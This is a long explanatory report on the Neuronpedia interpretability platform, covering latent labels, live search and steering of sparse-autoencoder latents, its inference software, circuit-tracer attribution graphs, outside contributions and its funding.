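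The most demanding test of labels is whether they contain enough information to replace the latents. In EleutherAI's *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?*, researchers predicted the latents' activations at one layer from their labels and ran the model on the predictions. The model's loss rose about as much as when they replaced the layer's output with zeros. They got a similar result with an SAE on the residual stream.

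This is a much harder standard than most readers of a label would apply, because small errors add up across thousands of latents. In an SAE with 16,384 latents, 80 of which should be active on a given token, a predictor that wrongly switches on just 1% of the others adds about 163 false latents, twice as many as the real ones. EleutherAI concluded that labels need to be more detailed. Neuronpedia's labels have been getting shorter, which makes an attribution graph easier to scan but gives a predictor even less information.

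## Running models on request: search, steering and the API

A dashboard shows the results of one run over one sample of text. Someone who reads the label 'instances of the word "analysis" and related phrases' may want to know whether the latent also fires on "analyst", "urinalysis" or the French "analyser", and the stored passages may include none of these. To find out, they have to run the model and its SAE on new text, which usually takes a GPU with both loaded. Neuronpedia keeps such machines running for many of its models, so visitors need no setup or GPU of their own, according to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*.

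### Testing one latent

Each dashboard has a box for new text. When a visitor types a sentence into it, the server takes four steps:

1. It splits the sentence into tokens.
2. It runs the model on them and reads each token's activation at the SAE's hook point.
3. It computes the latent's value for each token.
4. It returns the list of values to the page.

The third step takes very little computation because a single latent needs only its own row of the encoder matrix. For the Gemma SAEs with 16,384 latents, that means 2,304 multiplications per token instead of 37.7 million. Nearly all the computation goes into running the model. Neuronpedia considers these tests to take so little computation that it doesn't save their results.

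The same test is available through Neuronpedia's API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests that a visitor would otherwise make by hand. Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, used the API to check a latent for absorption. The latent, which he had found in one of Chanin's Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, seemed to fire on words beginning with Z. He tested it on all 427 Z-words from a Scrabble word list, and it fired on every one.

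Lin cautioned that this didn't mean anyone had solved absorption. The test also measures only missed words. A latent that fired on every English word would also have scored 427 out of 427, so a full test would include words on which the latent should not fire, such as "azure" and "cat". This matters because first-letter latents in other SAEs often fire on tokens that have the letter in the wrong place.

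### Searching all latents

Researchers often have a sentence and want to know which latents it activates. Neuronpedia's simplest search only compares the query with the latents' labels, so it can't answer this. An OpenAI model converts the query into 256 numbers that represent its meaning, and the site returns the labels with the most similar numbers, so a search for "cat" also finds "feline". This is fast, but it will usually miss a latent with a bad label.

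The second kind of search runs the model. In an example from Neuronpedia, the user picks Bloom's RES-JB set and enters a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*. The server runs GPT-2 Small on the sentence, passes the activations from all 12 layers through their SAEs and ranks the roughly 295,000 latents by their highest activation on any token. The user can then select the tokens "Great" and "Expectations" to rank the latents by the sum of their activations on those two tokens. The first result is now a latent that fires on "Great". The user can also limit the results to certain layers.

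Ranking latents by activation has drawbacks. Activation vectors are longer in some layers than in others, so a latent may come first mainly because of where it is in the model. Models also add a marker at the start of each text, and latents can fire so strongly on it that they push everything else down the list. Other latents fire on so many tokens that they appear in the results for almost any sentence.

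In April 2025 Lin added a third search that lets users hide the opening marker and any latent whose density is above a chosen threshold. It lists the strongest latents for each token separately and by default ranks them by how many tokens they fired on. For a text about Magna Carta, the first result fired on 14 tokens and had the label "historical references". This search covers only one SAE at a time, and its threshold can hide latents a user is looking for. Lin had to raise it to find a latent for all words beginning with Z, which fires much more often than one for "zebra".

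Neuronpedia saves the results of searches and steering, so a shared link opens without using a GPU again. Without the saved results, the page would take about 10 seconds longer to load, and much longer when the GPUs were busy.

### Steering

Tests and searches show which text activates a latent, but activations alone don't fully describe the latent's effect on the model's output (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*). To check whether the "say 8" latent makes the model write 8s, for example, a user can add its direction to the model's activations and see whether 8s become more frequent.

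This is steering, which Anthropic made famous in 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The default method in Neuronpedia's *Steering* guide is

x′ = x + m s d

Here x is the activation, d is the latent's direction and s is its strength, which the user sets with a slider. The multiplier m scales the strengths of all the chosen latents. The server makes this change while the model generates text, and the later layers use x′ instead of x. Neuronpedia then shows the normal and steered replies side by side.

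An API example in the guide applies a strength of 38.5 and a multiplier of 4 to a latent at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Directions in the *Gemma Scope* SAEs have length one, so this adds a vector of length 154 to the residual-stream activation. Activations at layer 12 of the same model have an average length of 149, and those at layer 20 are probably longer. The added vector is thus about as long as the activation itself, or somewhat shorter.

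Steering too strongly ruins the output because each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before processing it. Suppose the activation has length 149 and the added vector is perpendicular to it. Adding a vector of length 154 gives a total length of about 214, so rescaling shrinks the original activation to 70% of its usual size. Adding one of length 600 shrinks it to 24%, and the later layers receive little besides the added vector.

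Steered replies can drift off the subject well before they become gibberish. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024) gives three replies from a model, one without steering and two steered with a latent related to gender. Without steering, the model used both "he" and "she". At a factor of 5 it moved on to gender in nursing, and at 12 it rambled about the shortage of men in elementary teaching and made a grammatical mistake. Anthropic's factors aren't necessarily on the same scale as Neuronpedia's strengths. A good value for one latent may also be too weak or too strong for another, so a user learns very little from a single attempt that has no effect.

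Neuronpedia offers two other steering methods. The table shows what each does to the activation (4, 3) from the French contract example when the user steers with the legal direction, (1, 0).

| Method | What happens to the part along the direction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple additive, strength 5 | Increases by 5 | (9, 3) |
| Orthogonal decomposition, strength 5 | Becomes 5 times as large | (20, 3) |
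| Projection cap, strength 2 | Falls to 2 if it is higher | (2, 3) |

Multiplying can't introduce a concept that is absent, because any multiple of zero is zero. A cap changes only tokens outside the limit. Neuronpedia uses caps in its demonstration of the Assistant Axis, a direction that tracks how far a chatbot has drifted from its usual persona.

The guide describes a negative strength as removing a latent, which is only roughly true of the additive method. With the SAE from the earlier example, a token with the activation (1, 3) activates the French latent at 1.5 and the legal latent not at all. Steering with the legal direction at −4 changes the activation to (−3, 3), which leaves the French latent at 1.5 but activates the computer code latent at 3.5. A user who wanted less legal language has therefore added code to a token that had no legal language. With the second method, a strength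 of 0 would remove exactly the latent's existing contribution.

Users can also steer without an SAE by uploading their own direction, for example one from a probe.

### The parts behind the website

Neuronpedia consists of several programs that can run separately. The README that Ecosyste.ms copied in April 2026 lists four:

- The web application serves the pages and the public API.
- The database stores latents, passages, labels and user accounts.
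- The inference server runs a language model and its SAEs. Each model needs its own copy.
- The labelling server writes and scores labels with EleutherAI's Delphi.

Another server generates attribution graphs. Most visits use only the first two programs, because dashboards are already stored in the database. For a search or a steered reply, the web application passes the request to the inference server for the right model and saves the result.

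The programs communicate through a fixed interface written in OpenAPI, a standard format for specifying which requests a server accepts and what it must return. Neuronpedia's *Inference Server* package, which lets Python programs use the inference server, has 12 requests. They cover testing one latent, steering, the searches that run the model, and small jobs such as splitting text into tokens and finding latents with similar directions.

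Any server that answers these requests in the prescribed form can replace Neuronpedia's own. Lin gave this as a reason for publishing the code, since a research group could keep the website and use its own system for running models. However, OpenAPI doesn't officially support streaming, in which a reply appears as the model writes it, so Neuronpedia has to work around that. To add a new kind of request, a developer also has to change the specification and regenerate the code that depends on it before writing the request itself.

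The fixed list also restricts what visitors can do. *NNsight and NDIF* describes a more flexible service, the National Deep Inference Fabric, which *NNsight* comes from. Researchers write an experiment as ordinary code, and the service runs it on a shared copy of the model. They can read or change almost anything this way, but they have to know how to program.

### From TransformerLens to interp-engine

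Neuronpedia has changed the software inside its inference servers more than once. It began with TransformerLens, and by January 2026 it was using NNsight for several newer models, including gpt-oss-20b, so it did not have to wait for someone to rewrite each one for TransformerLens.

On 31 August 2026 Lin released interp-engine, a replacement that Decode Research had built in-house. It runs on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models to many people at once (Lin, 2026, *Introducing: interp-engine*). By mid-November 2026, Neuronpedia's documentation listed interp-engine as the software that runs its models.

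vLLM is fast partly because it keeps the intermediate results of attention for the text so far, so the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. vLLM also records whole sequences of GPU operations in advance and replays them. These shortcuts make it hard to read activations. Goodfire ran into the problem with SGLang, a similar program, and described it in Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*. The server joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list, cuts long texts into chunks and splits the model across several GPUs. A tool that copies an activation halfway through then has to work out whose token it belongs to. A recorded sequence of operations also leaves little room for code that reads activations only on some requests.

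According to Lin, standard vLLM gives access only to the residual stream, while interp-engine has 34 hook points with the same names in every model, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, so researchers can compare the same place in two models without looking up its name in each one.

Lin claims that interp-engine runs DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large open model, with over 40 times the throughput of Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library for running models. Lin also claims that it finished a demonstration of the Jacobian lens, Anthropic's method for seeing which concepts a model represents at each token, about 7 times faster than Transformers, with the same output. The figures probably differ because throughput counts tokens across many simultaneous requests, while the demonstration appears to time a single request.

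Decode Research ran both comparisons, and no outside group seems to have repeated them, though others could try because it has published results for several models. Transformers is also easy to beat, since its makers didn't design it mainly for serving many users. A comparison with unmodified vLLM would show how much the hook points slow it down, but Lin's post gives only the phrase "near-production speeds". Still, an improvement of roughly this kind is plausible. *vLLM Hook*, a presentation on a similar library from IBM, gives three runtimes for steering a small Microsoft model. Two are about 2.7 seconds, and the third, presumably for Transformers, is about 25 seconds.

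Accuracy matters at least as much as speed, because a live test should agree with the stored dashboards, which older software computed. Lin reports that Decode Research compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other programs on more than 50 models and found several errors in the other programs. Decode Research has published the scripts, so others can rerun the comparison.

### What a small host can serve

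Goodfire's work on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, shows how much computing and storage the largest models can require. Goodfire modified SGLang to copy activations from one layer while the model read text. One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten such machines could collect activations for 3 billion tokens in six hours. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes. These figures are also self-reported. Goodfire then trained an SAE on the activations and used it to steer the model while it was reasoning.

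Goodfire's job was easier than Neuronpedia's partly because its model only had to process existing text, while Neuronpedia's steered replies require generating new text. Generation is much slower, since a model can process many tokens of a given text at once but has to generate one token at a time. Neuronpedia also has to keep many models ready for users, while Goodfire could use its 80 GPUs for one night and then return them.

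Neuronpedia's front page listed 40 models in October 2026, from Pythia 70M to DeepSeek V4 Flash. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.3 70B alone needs 140 gigabytes of GPU memory to keep its weights loaded, even when nobody is using it. The site therefore doesn't run everything it displays. Neuronpedia's *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B* page has dashboards for latents that EleutherAI trained, but live search is off and users have to ask the team to enable it. Neuronpedia added Llama 3.3 70B in November 2025 with a limit of four prompts of 256 tokens per batch request, and added steering for it later that month.

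Usage limits keep the servers from overloading. In June 2025 Lin reported a record of 100,000 API calls in one day, a little more than one per second on average, though many of them may have been for stored pages, which need no GPU. Researchers who need more than the default limits can email Lin, who raises them free of charge for a set period.

Steering is limited to 240 requests per hour. At that rate, steering once with each of the 16,384 latents in a single SAE would take almost three days. At the 48 tokens per reply in the guide's example, an hour of requests produces about 23,000 tokens, counting both the normal and the steered replies. One of Goodfire's machines read that many tokens in under two seconds.

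Natural language autoencoders have a tighter limit. In May 2026 Lin and Chanin set it at 120 requests per user per hour, of up to 16 tokens each, or 1,920 tokens an hour. At that rate, a 10,000-token conversation would take more than five hours. The limit is probably this low because the verbalizer writes several paragraphs about every token. Lin expected interp-engine's speed to let him raise limits, host larger models and allow longer texts.

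Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* guide directs people who only want the stored data to bulk downloads instead of the API, partly to avoid "hammering our server". Neuronpedia is best suited to trying out an idea on a few latents and sharing the result. Researchers who want to test every latent in an SAE, or collect activations to train a new one, need their own GPUs and can run Neuronpedia's software on them.

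Neuronpedia can't offer these tools for the strongest closed models. Every request described in this section reads or changes activations, which requires the model's weights, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private. The companies would have to run the tools themselves or give Neuronpedia special access. The one partial exception is a set of attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic published with its own research. Visitors to Neuronpedia can explore these graphs, but they can't enter a new prompt or steer the model.

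## How outside research is added to Neuronpedia

Most of what Neuronpedia displays comes from outside research. A lab or an independent researcher provides trained weights or a new method, and Decode Research builds the interface, computes the dashboards and hosts the result. Neuronpedia describes its role as "everything else" besides the research.

A lab that publishes only weights reaches people who can program and have a GPU. A page on Neuronpedia also reaches people who have neither programming skills nor a GPU, and the lab doesn't have to maintain a website after its researchers have moved on. Decode Research gets new material, and often a function that it can reuse. Lin gives the example of AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods from Stanford. To host it, Decode Research added a way to search "concepts", an alternative to SAE latents, and all visitors can use this search. Decode Research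 can also learn from its collaborators. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) writes that Anthropic's researchers spent a lot of time helping his group and others implement their method for tracing circuits.

Researchers without a lab behind them take a more manual route. In April 2026 the repository's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms copied, asked someone with a new SAE to do the following:

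1. Upload the SAE to Hugging Face in SAELens's format.
2. Add an entry to SAELens's registry with the model, the location of the weights and the intended Neuronpedia address.
3. Run a program called SAEDashboard on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, which takes between 30 minutes and a few hours.
4. Convert the output with a script and send it to Lin.

The two tools are closely linked, since the same few lines of the registry entry specify where SAELens can find the weights and where their dashboards will be. The instructions were still marked "under construction" more than a year after Lin published the code.

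### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

*Gemma Scope* was the first very large job of this kind. Google DeepMind released the weights in summer 2024, well before Decode Research had generated most of the dashboards.

Something similar happened on a larger scale with the successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). Published on 19 December, it announced SAEs and transcoders for every layer of every Gemma 3 model. To make them, Google stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first release, and trained over a trillion parameters, compared with 27 billion in the largest Gemma 3 model. The release also includes tools for the chat versions of the models, which are important for studying refusals and jailbreaks, and cross-layer transcoders for following a computation through many layers.

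Google credited Neuronpedia with the interactive demonstration, but the full set of dashboards wasn't ready. On 28 January 2026, 40 days after the release, Chanin and colleagues expected to finish uploading the dashboards and labels by 14 February, and they promised in the newsletter to announce when everything was complete. The next issue, published on 21 April, had nothing about the upload, so it is unclear when the last dashboards went up.

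The delay probably made little difference to researchers who could download the weights and write their own code, but it mattered more to people who rely on the website. Neuronpedia gave no reason for the delay, though 64 million latents across the base and chat versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3 would be a lot for such a small group to handle.

### How circuit-tracer builds a graph

Neuronpedia's best-known collaboration is its web interface for circuit-tracer, Hanna and Piotrowski's library for drawing attribution graphs. These graphs show how latents in different layers led to a particular next token. The graphs for Gemma 2 2B use transcoders from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*. Anthropic announced the release on 29 May 2025.

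Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the procedure, which has five main steps:

1. The library runs the model on one prompt and records which transcoder latents fire on each token at each layer. The transcoders stand in for the model's blocks of neurons.
2. Wherever a transcoder's prediction differs from the block's real output, the library adds an error node for the difference, so that the parts still add up to what the model did.
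3. It freezes the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at the values they had on this prompt.
4. It computes the direct effect of every input token, latent and error node on every later latent and on the likeliest next tokens. By default it takes the ten likeliest tokens, or fewer if fewer account for 95% of the probability.
5. It prunes the graph, since the full one is too dense to read.

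Freezing the attention patterns and rescaling factors makes each latent's score a weighted sum of what came before it. If s is an earlier latent and t a later one, the strength of the link between them is

w = a_s (e_t · J d_s)

Here a_s is the activation of s, d_s is the direction that s writes, and e_t is the direction that t reads. The matrix J describes how the frozen attention and rescaling carry a vector from where s writes to where t reads. It leaves out the blocks of neurons in between because their latents have their own links.

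Suppose, as an invented example, that the residual stream has two numbers and J changes nothing. A "Texas" latent fires at 3 and writes (1, 0), a "capital" latent fires at 2 and writes (0, 1), and an error node contributes (0.5, −0.5). A later "say Austin" latent reads the direction (0.6, 0.8) and has a bias of −1. The links are

- from "Texas", 3 × 0.6 = 1.8
- from "capital", 2 × 0.8 = 1.6
- from the error node, 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.1

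The score is 1.8 + 1.6 − 0.1 − 1 = 2.3, so the latent fires. The links account for all of the score except the constant bias. Without "Texas", the score would be 0.5.

The library computes all the links into one latent with a single backward pass, the operation that training uses to compute gradients. An older approach switched off each active latent in turn and reran the model each time. If 100 latents fire per token at each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, a 12-token prompt has 31,200 active latents, so the older approach would need 31,200 runs. Those latents form up to 490 million pairs, so pruning is necessary. The user chooses how much of the total influence on the output to keep. In one example, Hanna and colleagues keep 80% for the nodes and 95% for the links.

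People do most of the remaining work by reading the dashboards of the surviving latents, grouping those that seem to do the same job into "supernodes" and labeling them. Neuronpedia helps by showing each latent's automatic label in the graph. The library doesn't provide these labels when it runs on a user's own computer. PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* lists three ways to use circuit-tracer, starting with Neuronpedia, followed by notebooks and the command line.

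### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The standard example is a prompt such as "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which most people would answer by thinking of Texas first. Anthropic's researchers had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku also takes this intermediate step. Hanna and colleagues built a graph for Gemma 2 2B and found latents for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin".

To test whether those latents affect the answer, they made a second graph for a prompt about Oakland and found the latents for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the activations of the Texas latents by −4 and set the California latents to ten times their original values. They limited the changes to layers 16 to 21. The model's probability for "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 30%.

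Lin ran a related test on Neuronpedia, which by August 2025 let users steer the nodes of a graph. When he suppressed the "capital" latents, the model answered "Texas". When he suppressed the Texas latents, it answered "Albany", the capital of New York. He called this "pretty strong evidence" for the circuit but not proof.

The result supports the idea that Gemma represents the state separately from its capital. But a latent's activation is never negative, so multiplying it by −4 puts the model in a condition it never reaches on its own. Neither Lin nor Hanna and colleagues report what happens if they steer unrelated latents equally strongly. That might sometimes change the answer too, though it would be surprising if the new answer were the capital of California.

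The graph also shows paths that can't be seen from the model's answer alone. In August 2025 Neuronpedia published a review of circuit research, written by researchers from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. It reports that Gemma 2 2B has "shortcut" paths from Dallas straight to Austin alongside the path through Texas. The model seems to work out the answer and recall it directly at the same time.

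Hanna and colleagues also reproduced an Anthropic finding about languages. Gemma normally completes the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" with "baloncesto". When they set the latents for Spanish to −2 times their original values throughout the reply, Gemma continued in English, still about basketball. This suggests that Gemma represents the sport and the language separately.

### What the graphs miss

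Freezing attention leaves a large part of the computation out of the graph. In the Dallas prompt, attention has to move information from the word "Dallas" to the end of the sentence. The graph shows that the information moved, but not why the model attended to that word.

Error nodes, which measure what the transcoders failed to capture, are another gap because nobody can interpret them. Researchers summarise the problem with a replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. Neuronpedia's review gives a score of 0.72 for one kind of transcoder on GPT-2, so about 28% of the influence was unexplained. The score fell slightly, to 0.705, after extra training that brought the replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's. The review reports that error nodes often prevent researchers from tracing the circuits that matter.

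Attribution graphs can also mislead readers about how a model represents things. Other researchers have evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition show latents that act like entries in a lookup table, each for some combination of inputs. The transcoders may reproduce the right output for each sum but lose the structure that connects the sums, because they are trained for accuracy and sparsity, not to preserve geometry.

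This is partly because each graph covers a single prompt. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but researchers have to compare many graphs to learn how it adds in general, and no one has a reliable way to merge them yet. The graphs are also better at showing why a model gave an answer than why it didn't give a different one, which is often the more important question when a model should have refused a request.

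Better transcoders help to some extent. For the review, four teams divided up eleven transcoder designs and compared them. Cross-layer transcoders generally did best, though ordinary ones weren't far worse. Cross-layer transcoders are also much larger, because each latent needs a separate set of output weights for its own layer and every later one. A 26-layer model therefore needs 351 decoder matrices instead of 26.

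### Later additions and use

When Anthropic released the tool, Neuronpedia could generate graphs only for Gemma 2 2B. It added Qwen3 4B that August, with prompts limited to 64 tokens and, at first, no steering. Version 0.3.1 of the library added support for Gemma 3 in January 2026. Users can now adapt the library to any Hugging Face Transformers model by writing a short mapping of the model's parts.

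The most important addition addresses frozen attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced graphs for Qwen3 1.7B that include Lorsa, OpenMOSS's sparse replacement for attention. Triangles in these graphs stand for Lorsa latents and circles for transcoder latents. Selecting a triangle shows which earlier latents made the model attend from one token to another. Attention depends on how well one token's query matches the other's key, so Neuronpedia lists pairs of contributing latents as well as single ones. So far this works for one small model, and any other model would need its own trained Lorsa.

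Users generated almost 5,000 graphs in the first two weeks, according to Lin, and the total had passed 7,000 when the review appeared in August. The rate fell from over 300 a day to roughly 40, which is normal after a launch that gets a lot of attention. A few enthusiasts could account for many of the graphs.

### Who brings work to the site

In October 2026 Neuronpedia's front page listed 35 releases from companies, academic groups and individuals. OpenMOSS has contributed SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and for a reasoning model based on it. EleutherAI trained SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, Goodfire for Llama 3.3 70B, and Alibaba for its own Qwen models. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, and Jordan Taylor contributed SAEs trained end to end, a method that rewards SAEs for preserving the model's output. Andy Arditi, Adam Karvonen and Bartosz Cywinski have releases under their own names. Seven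 of the 35 releases came from Decode's own people, Bloom and Chanin.

OpenAI's release needed the most adaptation. Its researchers had trained a transformer on Python code with most of its weights set to zero, which should make the model's circuits easier to follow. Lin and colleagues found that much of Neuronpedia's standard procedure didn't suit this model. Its neurons' negative activations are also meaningful, so they built a dashboard that shows the strongest examples of both signs. One neuron is strongly negative on Python's `sorted` function and strongly positive on the keyword `for`. The usual labelling prompts gave labels such as "snippets of code", which describes everything the model reads, so they wrote a new prompt for Python. They also had to simplify the sample text, because ordinary Python has comments and names containing words that the model never saw in training. They warned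 that nobody had fully validated the work and advised caution in using it for research.

Some projects use the same material but are not part of Neuronpedia. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim study individual weights of OpenAI's model on their own site, Weightpedia. They set one weight to zero, measure how much the model's predictions change on many passages, and try to write a rule for when the weight matters.

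### The open-source release

Decode Research published Neuronpedia's code and data under the MIT licence on 31 March 2025. Lin said it hadn't done so sooner because preparing such a site for outside users takes a lot of work, and the site's database structure was changing from week to week. About two months before the release, the team decided that the long-term benefits mattered more than adding new functions quickly, and put most major changes on hold to clean up and document the code.

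A group can fork Neuronpedia (make its own copy to modify) and load unpublished SAEs into a private version with dashboards, search and steering. Lin had the coding agent Claude Code build a small steering app from Neuronpedia's components, which took a single prompt and needed no fixes. His team had also tried turning the steering page into a tool for testing a model's safety, and suggested that others could adapt it to topics such as deception.

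The release was also meant to reduce Decode Research's workload. Each collaboration required engineering time, discussions with the method's inventors, and checks that the implementation was correct. Lin planned for researchers to write the technical parts themselves, while Decode Research handled the interface and scaling and merged the result into the public site. He expected his team to keep doing most of the work in the near term, and he thought the biggest risk was that outsiders would find the code too poorly documented or structured to use.

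The available evidence suggests that outside contributions have been modest. In June 2025 Lin thanked three people for code. One had let users reuse models already on their computers, another had added a request that splits text into tokens, and the third had written tests. The token request came from anthonyduong9, presumably the Anthony Duong whom SAELens lists as an author, so he wasn't quite an outsider. Lin also apologised for a backlog of contributions waiting for review, which suggests that the bottleneck had partly moved from writing code to checking it.

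By April 2026 the repository had 98 forks. This overstates the number of separate versions of Neuronpedia, because people also fork a repository to propose a small change, and many forks go unused. The large additions of that spring, including the attention graphs and the display for OpenAI's model, were still joint projects with Decode Research.

Outsiders have contributed more through uploads and separate tools than through changes to Neuronpedia's own code. Anyone can upload an attribution graph made with other software if it follows Neuronpedia's published file format, and a tool checks the file for errors before upload. Researchers at Goodfire uploaded a graph for GPT-2, and researchers at EleutherAI uploaded one for a small four-layer model. Michael J. Kenney then wrote a program that looks for recurring patterns of connections in any graph in this format, using a method from systems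 biology. Melissa Wessel built a page that shows two latents side by side, for example from the base and chat versions of a Gemma model.

### What a common host encourages

Because the graphs share a format, Kenney could write his program once and apply it to graphs from different models and labs, without asking the labs for data in a special form. Shared dashboards have the same advantage, and a link in a paper lets a reader check a claim about a latent in seconds.

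A common host can also steer researchers towards what it already supports. Gemma and Qwen made up three quarters of the 40 models on the front page in October 2026, with 18 and 12 models respectively. Someone who wants to start a project quickly will probably choose one of them. Neuronpedia's early practice also favoured popular choices. *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* described a form for researchers who wanted their SAEs hosted, and said the team could prioritise a model or method that many people requested.

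Neuronpedia isn't the main cause of the concentration, though, because researchers would favour Google's and Alibaba's models without it. Both companies publish strong models in many sizes, and Google paid for a complete set of SAEs. The site also supports OLMo, Llama and gpt-oss, which gives researchers some alternatives. Its front page probably has more influence over which methods people notice. Seven of the nine releases featured there came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Anthropic's fellows.

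The file formats seem less of a constraint, since Decode Research has repeatedly extended them for research that didn't fit. It even hosts AxBench, whose title includes "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". But each extension took Decode's time, so an unusual method from an unknown researcher is harder to get added than another SAE for Gemma.

The choice of examples may be the narrowest part. The Dallas prompt appears in Anthropic's original research, the circuit-tracer paper, the 2025 review, Lin's steering demonstration and the announcement of the attention graphs. Reusing it makes new methods easy to compare, but a method can do well on a two-step geography question and fail on a long conversation. Hanna and colleagues pointed out in late 2025 that nobody had yet used circuits to systematically study refusals, jailbreaks or reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached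 its answer.

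## Who pays for Neuronpedia and SAELens

The known funders of Neuronpedia and SAELens are charitable funds and one AI company, Anthropic. Neuronpedia is free to use and has no advertisements. According to its terms, it has "no method or plans for monetization".

Decode Research doesn't publish its own accounts. The closest figure to a total is in a grant application from around late 2024, in which Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (*Compositionality and Ambiguity*) said Bloom's projects had received over $500,000 through Decode Research and Neuronpedia. The table lists the money that either the funder or the recipient has confirmed.

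| When | Who paid | For what | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Manifund donation | The neuron-labelling game | $2,500 |
| 2023 | A funder outside Manifund that Lin didn't name | The game | $25,000 |
| 2024 | Long-Term Future Fund | One year of work on Neuronpedia | Not published |
| 2024 | Donors through Manifund | Computing costs for *Gemma Scope* dashboards and labels | Agreed in advance, not published |
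| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | General support of Decode Research | $133,000 |
| About 2025 | Neel Nanda, through Manifund | SAELens and other Decode projects | $6,800 |
| Undated | Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving | Not stated | Not published |
| Undated | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Not stated | Not published |
| Undated | Anthropic | Not stated | Not published |
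| Ongoing | Public donations | Neuronpedia, SAELens "and more" | Not published |

The published amounts add up to $167,300, of which about $160,000 dates from 2024 or earlier. Even if Bloom's half million included all of that $160,000, more than two thirds of the half million came from grants of unknown size. Neuronpedia's front page lists the three undated supporters and ends the list with "and others", so there may be more.

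Two of the rows could overlap with other funding. In 2023 Lin mentioned a three-month grant from a fund in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. The grant may be the same money as the $25,000. The public donation page names one donor, David Chanin, who maintains SAELens.

### How the funders choose

Manifund funds projects through regrantors, experts who each decide alone how to spend part of a shared fund. Manifund (2025) gave each regrantor a budget of at least $100,000 for grants of roughly $5,000 to $50,000, and had raised $2.25 million for that year. Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was one of the first ten regrantors that year.

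Nanda's comment on Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects* shows how informal funding can be. He had asked Chanin to apply, then funded the full $6,800. He praised Lin's engineering but was sad that Curt Tigges, "the main one with a research background", had decided to leave Decode Research. He thought Chanin's research experience would fill the gap. A committee that didn't know them would have struggled to make that judgement for such a small grant.

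The drawback is that so much depends on one person's tastes and contacts. Nanda has also mentored Bloom, and his team at Google DeepMind made *Gemma Scope*, which brings a lot of traffic to Neuronpedia. These ties make him very well informed about the projects, but they also mean he isn't a neutral funder.

The Long-Term Future Fund supported Neuronpedia for a year from early 2024. Its payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, lists no grant under Lin's or Neuronpedia's name. Some grantees asked the fund to anonymise or omit their grants, and Neuronpedia's grant may also fall outside the period, so the amount remains unknown. Several fund managers assessed applications and voted on them. The fund accepted 159 of 825 applications (19%), or 24% excluding those it rejected without a full review. It paid out about $5.4 million through 141 grants, an average of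 $38,000.

The report describes a request from Alignment Ecosystem Development for money to maintain the roughly 15 websites and services it runs for people in AI safety. The manager who investigated was strongly in favour, but two others who looked closely weren't convinced. Some managers worried that the group was spreading itself too thin. Oliver Habryka, another manager, argued that good infrastructure often provides "illegible and diffuse support", meaning help that reaches many people but is hard to measure. The managers voted to approve the $99,330 grant. The fund generally leaned towards funding when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral.

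The fund had already paid for some of the work that Neuronpedia and SAELens rely on. It gave Hoagy Cunningham $35,923 for research on sparse autoencoders and Bryce Meyer, who maintains TransformerLens, $50,000 to build open interpretability tools. But in the same report, the managers said they were raising their bar for mechanistic interpretability grants because other funders and employers had become interested in the field.

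The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more mathematical method, the S-process. Each of its advisers, called recommenders, draws a curve for each applicant showing how valuable the next dollar would be at every level of funding. Jaan Tallinn, the funder, draws similar curves for how much he wants to defer to each recommender. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the money, the recommenders discuss and adjust their curves, and Tallinn makes the final changes.

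Suppose a recommender has $100,000 to divide between two projects. She values the first dollar to project A at 10 points and the first dollar to project B at 6, and each value falls by one point for every $10,000 that project receives. To get the most value, she gives the first $40,000 to A, after which another dollar to either project is worth 6 points. She then splits the remaining $60,000 evenly, so A ends with $70,000 and B with $30,000, and another dollar to either would be worth 3 points.

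The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $86,000 for Decode Research from the six recommenders of the main track and nothing from two smaller tracks on fairness and freedom. The other $47,000 came from a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated adviser that averages all the recommenders' curves with equal weight. Decode received 2.8% of the money allocated through the simulated adviser but only 0.7% of the main track's, possibly because several recommenders liked the project moderately but few of the most influential ones put it near the top. If so, the Long-Term Future Fund, which prefers projects that excite one manager, might have suited Decode less well.

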